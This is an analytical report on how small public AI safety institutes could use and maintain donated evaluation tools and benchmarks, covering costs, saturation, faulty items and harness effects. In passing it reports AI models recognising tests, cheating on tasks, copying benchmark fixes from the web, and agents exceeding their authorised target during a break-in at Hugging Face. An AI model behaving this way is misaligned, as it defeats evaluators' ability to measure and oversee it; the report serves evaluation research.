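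Use by specialist evaluators is better documented. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own software for Inspect after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, has built its own evaluation platform on top of Inspect. But these organisations could have managed without a free tool. METR's share of one grant was about $17 million, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

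The institute also says other government institutions have adopted Inspect, but doesn't name them. Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit that maintained the test library in 2025, lists the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the library's users, and two of the center's staff had sent detailed feedback. The EU's AI Office and Australia appear to have used Inspect in a joint test. These examples all come from rich governments, so they are little evidence of whether an under-resourced institute can use and maintain the software.

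### Three joint tests

The joint tests show more about smaller institutes. Ten of them belong to what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has published three joint tests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) recorded each institute's part in all three and found no later ones.

| Exercise | Who ran models | Other contributors | Software |
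|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Other members commented | Inspect and Moonshot |
| Ten languages, 2025 | Singapore, with separate checks by Japan and Australia | Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, UK | Moonshot |
| Agents: fraud and data leaks, 2025 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Australia, Canada, Japan, Kenya | Moonshot |
| Agents: cybersecurity, 2025 | UK, EU, Australia | Canada, Kenya, South Korea | Inspect |

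Moonshot is Singapore's counterpart to Inspect.

The pilot showed how easily two competent teams can get different scores from the same test. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that three institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B on the same school maths problems. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. After the teams shared their code and read each other's logs, they found differences in how the software extracted answers and how much text the model was allowed to write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

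Nothing had crashed, so an institute working alone could easily have published 89.9%. On a reading test, the scores were 73.3 for the UK, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the US. The US team had put more work into its instructions to the model and asked it to reason step by step. Nobody had made a mistake in this case, so debugging could not show which score was right.

In the second exercise, Singapore ran two open models in all ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the models hosted slightly differently. The other institutes mainly translated prompts, judged the answers and analysed the results.

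The third exercise tested agents, whereas earlier ones had asked models questions. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that France tried another model and rewrote the judge's instructions, while South Korea varied the models' size and *temperature*, which sets how random their answers are. In the cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU and Australia first agreed on common settings and then changed them one at a time. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that only three members ran the cybersecurity tests.

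Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and the simulated tools the agents needed, but Singapore ran the tasks. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises. They also found none for Canada, so national income can't be the whole explanation. The two institutes may have preferred to specialise in languages and analysis, or they may have run tests that the reports leave out.

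Kenya's contribution was still valuable. The third exercise used two AI judges to decide whether an agent had behaved safely, and human annotators checked their decisions. One judge's decisions differed from the annotators' on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Without Kiswahili speakers, even an institute with excellent software would have got unreliable results in that language, and probably would not have noticed.

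### What the institutes have to work with

The UK institute has about 250 staff, several times as many as the EU unit that supervises the most powerful models. Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record that it has its own computing power.

Nonprofit evaluators can have far more money than a small public institute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, lists a $22.7 million grant from October 2026 in *Funders*. The same donor gave it $600,000 for computing three months earlier.

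A small institute can borrow expertise from elsewhere in its government. For the second joint exercise, Australia used researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). This probably works best where the science agency already employs AI researchers.

### Moonshot, AI Verify and Petri

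Inspect and Moonshot are both free tools that send test tasks to language models and score the answers. Singapore put the prompts and metrics from the second joint exercise on Moonshot, so Kenya could in principle rerun the Kiswahili test without asking anyone.

AI Verify is an older Singaporean toolkit for more conventional AI, such as a model that scores loan applications. It includes technical tests, such as whether the model treats groups differently, and a checklist on how the company manages the system. A regulator with few technical staff could probably start with the checklist because it requires no access to the model, though a company's answers are weaker evidence than test results.

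Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates more of the work. The user writes a short instruction describing a situation, such as an employee asking for help hiding a fraud. An "auditor" model then plays out the scenario with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for signs of deception, flattery or cooperation with harmful requests. With the first release, Anthropic reported results for 14 models and 111 such instructions.

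This saves writing every message by hand, but someone has to pay for three models instead of one. A person also has to decide whether the judge is right. Models sometimes detect that they are in a test, which makes their behaviour a poor guide to how they would act in real use. Dish, an add-on to Petri's third version, makes the scenarios more realistic by using a model's real instructions and surrounding software.

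Petri also came from a company whose own models it tests. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic transferred Petri's development to a nonprofit in May 2026. Anthropic said the move would help others see the results as neutral. By then, the UK institute had made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. A public body has clearly adopted the tool, but it is again one of the best equipped.

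### What one test round costs

The cost of a test round has two main parts, the models and the staff:

$$C = N \times R \times T \times p + H \times w$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $R$ the number of attempts at each task, $T$ the number of tokens used per attempt, and $p$ the price per token. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. $H$ is the number of staff hours and $w$ the cost per hour.

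The joint exercises provide realistic values for the first part. The second exercise had 699 prompts in each language, and Singapore's main results came from one attempt at each prompt. The cybersecurity tests had 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. In a third example, Epoch AI capped spending at $300 per problem on a set of 68 problems, for a maximum of $20,400.

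List prices differ greatly between models and change often, so the table uses an average price of $5 per million tokens for what the model reads and writes. It counts staff time at $50 an hour. Each question uses 2,000 tokens, including the judge's, and a person spends three minutes checking the answer. Setting up the question set and writing the report take another 80 hours, while an agent test takes 240 hours in total.

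| Test of one model | Cost of models | Cost of staff | Staff share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set: 699 prompts, once each | $7 | $5,750 | Over 99% |
| Cybersecurity tasks: 119 tasks, ten attempts, 2.5 million tokens | Up to $14,875 | $12,000 | At least 45% |
| Same tasks: five attempts, 1 million tokens | Up to $2,975 | $12,000 | At least 80% |
| Epoch AI's 68 problems, capped at $300 each | Up to $20,400 | $12,000 | At least 37% |

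Staff account for nearly all of the cost of the question set, and would still account for about 89% if the model cost a hundred times as much. For the full cybersecurity test, the maximum model cost exceeds the staff cost once the price rises above about $4 per million tokens.

The third row uses two findings from the exercise. Seah and colleagues report that extra tokens hardly helped after the first million, and that going from five attempts to ten barely reduced the uncertainty. Applying both findings cuts the maximum model cost by 80%. The exercise tested only two models, and a newer model might make good use of a larger token limit, so a small institute should check the findings with a short trial before relying on them.

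Some models also waste tokens. On the harder of the two cybersecurity benchmarks, one model failed roughly 358 of 400 attempts and ran out of tokens in about 81% of those failures. That means about 290 failed attempts used the full 2.5 million tokens each. At $5 per million tokens, those attempts alone would cost about $3,600.

When the test is repeated, the models account for a larger share of the cost, because staff need to set it up only once. Suppose setup takes 120 of the 240 hours. Testing ten models would then take 1,320 hours, or $66,000 of staff time, plus up to $148,750 for the models. The total, up to about $215,000, is 72% of the $300,000 that the first section's hypothetical regulator has for all its technical work. Epoch AI's $600,000 for computing would pay for 29 runs of its 68 problems at the maximum price.

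Safety tests can also be very cheap. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of 100 harmful requests in six languages that took about two hours on one consumer computer. There was no fee for the model because it was small, open and ran on the same machine. The researchers dropped 25 requests that turned out to measure ability instead of safety. Of the remaining 75, none got an unsafe answer in English and eight did in Swahili.

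But software translated the prompts, and another small model judged the answers. AI judges were often wrong about Kiswahili in the joint exercise, so a Kiswahili speaker needs to check the eight answers judged unsafe. The test is a good way to find where to look more closely, but a regulator could hardly base a fine on it.

### Does free software remove the barrier?

J.J. Allaire, who created Inspect, argues in *Case Study* (2024) that open software such as Inspect makes it much easier for new organisations to take part, lets outsiders check the methods, and improves the tests faster because many users contribute. Apollo's experience supports the first claim. Inspect saved this specialist company months of engineering, which a regulator with two programmers probably could not have done at all.

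Shared software also makes it easier to find errors. The pilot teams could trace the gap in their maths scores because they had each other's code and logs. They could not have done this with a commercial product whose workings were secret.

But writing the software was only part of the work, as the UK institute itself says in its Engineering Playbook, a free guide to the rest of its system. Evaluators also need a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to control and record what they send to model providers, and computers to host large open models. The institute says much of this work is "invisible, rarely documented". Publishing the guide helps, but a team still has to build and run what it describes.

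Free software doesn't give an institute permission to test a model, either. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects and found none with documented access to a model before its release or to the inner workings of a proprietary model. One project relied on five short-term sources of computing. When short-term computing credits run out, an institute still has working software but can't afford to test the next model.

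The African projects also show that expensive hardware is not always the obstacle. A South African team used university computers and rented cloud services to study sentiment in local languages, with no outside funding. A Spanish team needed just one consumer graphics card to evaluate a medical model with scans from five African countries. Doctors at the African hospitals collected the scans, but people in Spain designed and ran the analysis.

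Interpreting the results is probably the hardest work to avoid. In one cybersecurity task, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, so four of ten attempts failed. The score alone would make the model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it was. An evaluator had to read the log to find the mistake.

AI coding assistants may reduce some of this work. Inspect's documentation is now available in a format that language models can read, and a plugin enables coding assistants to monitor a test and interpret its log. This could help a small team a lot with installation and routine faults, but officials who have never run an evaluation may not recognise when the assistant's explanation is wrong.

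Free software seems to remove the first barrier for almost everyone, but it removes the later ones for very few. It matters most to an institute that already has two or three capable people and some money for computing but could not have built a harness itself. An authority without technical staff gains little until it hires some.

### Who keeps the tools working

Any institute that adopts these tools also depends on the people who maintain them:

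| Tool | Who maintains it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs | UK government, at least in part |
| Inspect Evals, the test library | Generality Labs | UK institute's contract and private donors in 2025, unclear since |
| Petri | Meridian Labs | Anthropic until the transfer, unclear since |
| Moonshot and AI Verify | AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's government set up | Unclear |

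Inspect changes often. The UK institute published *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) on 20 May and *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) on 26 September. If it released every number in between, a new version came out about every three days. Both carry the label "beta", meaning the developers do not yet consider the software finished.

A user can skip most Inspect updates, but not for long. The November version of the test library requires Inspect 0.3.285 or later, so an institute that had installed September's version of Inspect would have to upgrade. Upgrading takes minutes when it works, but a careful institute would then rerun an old test to check that the scores had not changed.

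The test library nearly lost most of its maintenance in autumn 2025. Arcadia Impact had asked the UK institute to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5. Budget limits and a new tax requirement reduced the funding to 1.2 full-time staff, which gave the project about two-thirds of the engineering hours it considered the bare minimum. Governments were using the library to prepare for testing models before release.

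Users were already finding that some tests crashed, some had badly set-up tools that distorted the results without warning, and several had stopped working after a change in other software. Staff at the UK and US institutes had to do their own quality checks, which duplicated effort. Arcadia Impact asked private donors for $50,000 to address these problems. Two of the donors, Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda, thought a larger funder should take over in the long run.

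Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the library and accepts code only from contributors it has approved. Others can report a problem and upload their logs. The restriction should protect quality, but an institute that finds a bad Kiswahili translation may have to wait for Generality Labs to correct it.

Much of the remaining expertise is at Meridian Labs, which Allaire founded. It helps develop Inspect and now runs Petri, and the UK AI Security Institute lists it as the maintainer of several add-ons. Keeping related tools at one organization helps them work together, but if Meridian lost its funding or a few key engineers, the maintenance of several tools could suffer at once.

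Inspect's licence allows anyone to copy the code and keep developing it without the original developers. METR could probably do that, since it already contributes to Inspect and has built its own platform around it. A small institute could not maintain a separate version for long, so in practice it relies on METR, Apollo and the UK government needing the software too.

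## How quickly AI tests go out of date

An institute has to keep Inspect working and also update the tests that run on it, because they go out of date. A technician could have recalibrated the neglected radiation detector in Georgia, but an AI test that runs perfectly can stop distinguishing between models because the models have changed.

Suppose a donor gave a small institute three tests in mid-2025. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 programming problems. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 had 50 research-level maths problems, and METR's task suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software. Epoch AI and METR keep problems private, so the institute would have to rely on published scores for those two tests. By November 2026, Epoch AI and METR had repaired their tests, and OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified, had stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

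### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models get almost everything right. When FrontierMath Tier 4 came out, the best model solved about 5% of it, or two or three problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6%. The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch AI had corrected 12 problems and removed seven in June, as its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains. That left 43 problems, two of them public, and 97.6% matches 40 of the 41 private ones.

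A better model could gain only one more problem, and even that might be luck. If Astra had the same 40/41 chance on every problem, it would get all 41 right in about 36% of attempts:

$$\left(\tfrac{40}{41}\right)^{41} \approx 0.36$$

A perfect score from the next model would therefore be poor evidence of progress. The test can still distinguish weaker models from one another, so it remains useful to an institute that mostly deals with small or old models.

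METR's test is harder to saturate because it measures how long a task a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, on which it should succeed half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a curve, which in simplified form is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a human expert needs, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Take $\beta = 1$ and compare a model that has a 16-hour horizon with one that has a 32-hour horizon. On one-hour tasks they succeed 94% and 97% of the time, which is hard to tell apart. On 16-hour tasks they succeed 50% and 67% of the time, so METR needs plenty of long tasks to see the difference.

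Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite METR introduced in January 2026 took humans 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. On five such tasks, the two models in the example would differ by less than one completed task on average. In February METR (2026) called the new suite "nearly saturated", and since May it has warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Shortly before that warning, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

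Scores near the limit also depend more on how the analyst calculates them. METR (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less.

METR published its next update on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. That should raise the 16-hour limit, but the new limit probably won't be high enough for long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

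### Faulty items

A test item is faulty if it can score a correct answer as wrong, or the reverse. Faults matter more as models improve, because once a model solves the sound items, many of its remaining failures come from the faulty ones.

OpenAI began to doubt SWE-bench Verified, a test of AI coding ability, when progress on it slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One problem involved changing a program that draws diagrams of code, but its tests accepted only solutions with a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the instructions. In another, the instructions covered one bug, but the tests checked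 fixes for three.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI picked because a model had trouble with them. That is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. A model that failed those 82 and solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best score, 80.9%, was less than three points lower, so the test had almost no room left to show real progress.

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but by July it had audited that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An institute that had followed OpenAI's advice would have had to switch tests again within months. If all the broken tasks rejected correct answers, scores should stop at about 70%, but the best model had reached 80.3%. Some broken tasks instead accept incomplete fixes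 because their tests are too weak, and models may also have guessed or remembered details that the instructions left out.

Expert mathematicians wrote original problems for FrontierMath, whereas the coding problems came from existing software projects, but FrontierMath's problems had just as many faults. Epoch AI's June revision covered Tier 4 and the 300 easier problems in Tiers 1–3. It corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcement, reports that scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. A regulator that used the old version only to identify the strongest model would have lost little, but one that had to act when a model passed 50% could have acted too late.

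METR (2026) made repairs on a similar scale in January, removing 15 of its 170 tasks and updating 53 (40% in total), mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring was wrong or models could cheat. It also added 73 tasks. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. Comparing a new model's score on the old tasks with METR's new figures would therefore have been misleading.

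### Exposure

Exposure means that a model saw test problems or their answers during training. It is hard to avoid with SWE-bench Verified because its problems and solutions come from public software projects.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 rounds to try to get them to recall the solution. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details they could hardly have guessed. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini produced the problem's description and the correct fix, including the line numbers.

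A model that has already seen a few of a test's problems can appear to have improved a lot. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone. Together they are worth 6.2 points on a 500-problem test, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. Earlier models may have solved some of them too, so this doesn't prove that the rise came from memory, but an institute that saw only the scores could not have ruled that out.

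Models can also look up answers during a test. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports a study by Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. In 63% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved, it had found the fix in the project's history or on the web. After Cursor blocked both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Tasks with copied fixes had made up about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix. The 73.0% may still be too high, since the model may have learned some fixes in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because of such copying.

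Keeping a test's problems private helps it stay useful for longer, but also makes it harder to give to regulators. A regulator can inspect and run a public test by itself, although every developer can do the same. To use a private test, the regulator has to trust its owner, who may have ties to the industry. For example, Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

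### Dependence on the harness

The same model can get very different scores on the same test if the software around it changes. In 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses on the same day. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter also kept its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. The table shows three of the six levels of reasoning effort that ARC Prize tested:

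| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar jump in July for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so such a large effect should not have been a complete surprise.

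News reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake too. The fair comparison was between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. About 37 points of the apparent 92-point gain came from the change of harness and settings.

Both of Astra's scores are valid. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same conditions. A regulator would learn more from the Provider Adapter about what a product can do in customers' hands. An institute with an old harness could easily underestimate a dangerous capability.

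Harness effects are often much smaller than this. When METR moved from its own software to Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0, all within METR's wide margins of error. METR could tell only because it had run the models in both. The Center for AI Safety did a similar check for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, in which it fixed some problems in its testing framework and tried to reproduce OpenAI's published scores for GPT-5.4.

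### What repairs involve

The published audits required far more labour than a small institute has:

| Repair | Checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 2024 | Three experts on each of 1,699 problems | 500 problems kept |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2026 | At least six engineers on each of 138 problems | About 82 flawed |
| SWE-bench Pro, 2026 | AI screening, then five engineers on each of 286 tasks | 249 broken, by the engineers' count |
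| FrontierMath, 2026 | AI-assisted review, then human review | 135 problems corrected, 12 removed |

The second audit took at least 828 individual reviews and the third 1,430. If each review took an hour, three full-time employees would need about seven weeks for the second and twelve for the third. They would also have to be experienced programmers and, for FrontierMath, research mathematicians.

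AI made it easier to find errors in tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the corrected set came out a month later. For SWE-bench Pro, an AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and engineers found 249. AI seems less useful for writing replacements. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful.

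After a test is repaired, someone has to run the models on it again. When Epoch AI found a mistake in one Tier 4 problem in January, it re-ran that problem on every model that had scored over 10%, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models on its new test suite, partly because some were no longer available. A full METR evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, including human checks for cheating.

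Many tests also need a human baseline, a record of how well or how quickly people do the same tasks. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and paid each $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. If each attended one session, the total was about $57,500 before bonuses.

Expert baselines cost much more. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, and it uses only successful attempts to time a task. It had human timings for just 5 of the 31 tasks that it expected to take eight hours or more. If an institute paid $100 an hour for three successful attempts at each of 30 tasks, and each attempt took 40 hours, it would spend $360,000, more than the yearly technical budget of the first section's hypothetical regulator.

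The cost also rises as models become more capable. METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the tasks needed to challenge the best models become about seven times longer in a year, and experts have to be paid for about seven times as many hours on each task.

METR has about 30 employees and free computing credits from AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* Even so, it could not keep up with new models. After its May update, its website still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement.

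### What a small team can do

Two or three technical staff could not have repaired any of these tests, but they could have noticed that something was wrong. An easy check is to give the test to two models that clearly differ in ability. If both score 95%, the test is too easy for models at that level.

Another check is to read a few of the model's failures. If 30% of them come from faulty items, ten failures picked at random will include at least one faulty item 97% of the time ($1-0.7^{10}$). Recognising the fault takes some skill in the subject, but one clear case is enough to justify asking the test's maker about it.

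Staff can also block web access during a test and record the model version, harness and settings with every score. Recording these details takes little time, and without them nobody can tell later whether two scores are comparable.

An institute could write a small set of its own questions, perhaps in a national language, and keep it secret. If a model does much better on a public test than on private questions of similar difficulty, it may have seen the public ones. Fifty questions can reveal only a large gap, because a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points. The institute also has to keep the questions out of future training data. METR requires providers of open models not to retain data from its private tasks, and an institute should ask for the same.

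An under-resourced institute would need other organisations to supply new difficult tests, expert baselines and large audits. It would also need them to tell it when a test has changed or is no longer worth using. OpenAI and Epoch AI published their corrections openly, but an institute that had downloaded SWE-bench Verified in 2025 would have had to look for those corrections itself.

### Tests of bias and legal compliance

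Tests of bias or legal compliance may last longer than tests of ability, though there is little direct evidence of this. Saturation matters less when a test checks a minimum standard rather than ranking models. A test of whether chatbots tell users that they are machines is still valid when every chatbot passes, because it can still detect one that later fails.

Some of these tests also use new data each time. New York's bias audits, for instance, normally use real hiring records, and a developer can't train a model on next year's applicants. The formula for the impact ratio stays the same however capable the model becomes.

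Fixed sets of questions don't have this protection. A model can learn the expected answers to a public bias test as easily as it can learn the fix to a public programming problem. Test items can also be faulty, as many were in the six-language safety test in the previous section.

Models can also quickly reach the best possible score on a test of behaviour. After its AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra 0%. A score of zero can't show whether Astra behaves better or recognised the test.

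Compliance tests also go out of date when the law changes. Since the EU's Omnibus, a checklist from mid-2025 would have the wrong dates for the high-risk AI rules and no question about the new ban on non-consensual sexual images. But a lawyer could fix both in an afternoon, without timing experts or rerunning any models.

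## Ways to arrange upkeep after handover

A small institute can notice that a test is out of date but usually needs another organisation to repair it, and somebody has to pay for that work every year. Which arrangement is likely to help depends on why tools fall out of use. Research on foreign aid offers three explanations: recipients lack skills and money, they have little reason to maintain the tools, or they wanted them mainly for appearances.

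### Why tools fall out of use

If skills and money are missing, training and a budget should fix the problem. The lower breakdown rates in hospitals with trained technicians support this. A text hosted by Sweden's Expert Group for Aid Studies (EBA, 2021) argues that someone must budget for recurrent costs, but also that donors should aim for systems that can survive instead of rescuing single projects after the aid ends. The strongest objection comes from places that had both training and support. Officers at the Megaports still did few second scans, and New York's investigators hardly used experts who worked for the same city.

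Elinor Ostrom led a study of incentives in Swedish aid, *Aid, Incentives, and Sustainability* (Ostrom, Gibson and colleagues, 2002). Her team did 111 interviews in Stockholm and 66 in India and Zambia, where they examined five projects. One problem they discuss is the *Samaritan's dilemma*. A donor who cares about a clinic will want to help whenever its machine fails. The clinic knows this, so it has less reason to look after the machine.

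A simple calculation shows when neglect pays. Suppose a working tool is worth $V$ to the recipient over the next year, upkeep costs $m$, and a neglected tool always fails. If the donor replaces a failed tool with probability $p$, the recipient gains $V-m$ from maintaining it and $pV$ from neglecting it. Maintenance is the better choice only when

$$m < (1-p)V$$

If a tool is worth $100,000 to a regulator and upkeep costs $30,000, maintenance pays for the regulator as long as the chance that the donor would replace the tool is below 70%. The donor could threaten never to replace a broken tool, but the threat is hard to believe because a replacement would help patients.

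Donors' staff also have weak incentives to care about upkeep. Sida's *Incentive Analysis* (2002), the Swedish aid agency's summary of a study it commissioned, reports that two-thirds of the staff interviewed said their managers actively monitored how fast money went out. More than four in five thought evaluations did little to help them learn. Consultants hoped for further contracts from Sida, so they had reason to keep control of a project instead of handing decisions to the recipient. Svensson adds in *The Institutional Economics of Foreign Aid* that people affected by aid cannot vote in the country that pays for it, and voters there seldom learn what the aid achieved.

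Sida rejected a suggestion to tie staff careers to how long projects last, because staff would then choose easy projects in easy countries. A more basic objection is that a recipient with no money will neglect a machine whether or not it expects a replacement. The Nepalese hospital that waited five months for an X-ray repair had little need for a better incentive. Interviews can show what people think their incentives are, but not how much of the neglect those incentives cause.

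*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2013) offers the third explanation, *isomorphic mimicry*. A government adopts the outward form of a successful organisation elsewhere, and the form hides the fact that little is working. A later book chapter of the same title, by Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, describes the result as "looks like" taking the place of "does". According to a passage quoted in Devpolicy's *Confronting capability traps*, donors encourage this because measuring money spent or reforms adopted is more attractive than measuring whether anything works better. Pritchett and colleagues also describe *premature load bearing*, in which donors expect so much of a new system so soon that they undermine local learning and political support.

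Mimicry predicts that officials will keep tools for show. The recipients who used their radiation detectors only when a US delegation visited fit this prediction very well. But an idle tool looks the same whether officials wanted it for show or have nobody to run it, so the idea is hard to disprove. A country can also have the equipment before it is able to use it properly. Georgia, for example, at first used an uncalibrated detector but later took over responsibility for its equipment.

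Someone who wants to know which explanation applies could look for different signs:

| Explanation | What to look for | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing skills and money | Staff ask for help, and use stops when a trained person leaves | Permanent posts, training and a yearly budget |
| Weak incentives | Upkeep is worst where a donor usually pays for repairs or replacements | Making neglect costly or use rewarding |
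| Imitation | Use rises before visits and audits, then falls | Judging the recipient by decisions that used the tool |

More than one can be true of the same office, of course.

### Checks before acceptance and cost-sharing

The cheapest arrangement is to stop unsuitable donations before they arrive. The World Health Organization (WHO) has published guidance on equipment donations for donors and recipients, which it updated in 2011. Several charities and industry groups have their own versions. According to the National Academy of Medicine, such guidance aims to teach donors good practice and help recipients decide whether to accept a donation. The device maker Medtronic, for example, asks applicants whether local doctors can provide follow-up care and requires them to sign a certificate guaranteeing ongoing maintenance.

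The checks take little more than staff time, and the poor first-year record of donated machines in Honduras, Rwanda and Cambodia gives some indirect support for them. But the Academy says the effect of the guidance still needs research. A signed promise of maintenance also provides no money for it, and a hospital that badly needs a machine will probably sign even if it can't afford the upkeep.

Cost-sharing requires recipients to help pay for upkeep, which is harder than signing an agreement. It is close to one of four conditions that Ostrom and colleagues consider necessary, though not sufficient, for lasting results, which is that recipients commit some of their own resources. The other three are that recipients ask for the aid, have some control over it, and have clear responsibilities, including a say in whether the project continues.

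Higher use among recipients who pay would not prove that paying changes their behaviour, because regulators who would use a tool anyway may be more willing to pay for it. Suppose that 40 of 100 regulators would use a tool whether or not they paid. If all 40 agree to pay a share of the cost, and so do 15 of the others, 40 of the 55 who pay (73%) will use it, compared with 40% of the full group, although nobody behaves differently. If ten of the 40 cannot afford the payment, the rate among those who pay is still 67% (30 of 45), but those ten go without a tool they would have used.

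Asking an under-resourced regulator to contribute staff time may be fairer than asking for cash. It also tests whether the regulator can provide staff, which matters because most free software fails for lack of staff. Cash contributions had a mixed record in the Megaports programme.

### Service contracts

A donor can also provide upkeep along with the machine. BD, a maker of medical and laboratory equipment, treats donation recipients as customers and signs a two-year service agreement where one is applicable. The National Academy of Medicine reports that the agreement typically also covers reagents, the chemicals an analyser needs to run tests. BD pays for all of it. Before donating, it works with a nonprofit to check that the equipment is suitable and technical support is available.

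This should prevent many early failures, but in the third year the laboratory has to find the money for service and reagents.

Laboratories can avoid a fixed handover date with a *reagent rental* contract. The supplier provides and services the analyser, and the laboratory pays through the price of the reagents. The supplier loses income when the machine breaks, so it has a reason to repair it quickly. If the machine and its servicing cost $12,000 a year and the chemicals cost $2 per test, a laboratory that does $n$ tests has to pay

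$$2 + \frac{12{,}000}{n}$$

dollars per test to cover the costs. That is $3.20 for 10,000 tests a year and $8 for 2,000. These prices are invented, but small laboratories will pay more per test under any contract of this type, unless somebody subsidises them or several buy together. The laboratory may also be unable to switch to cheaper reagents from another company.

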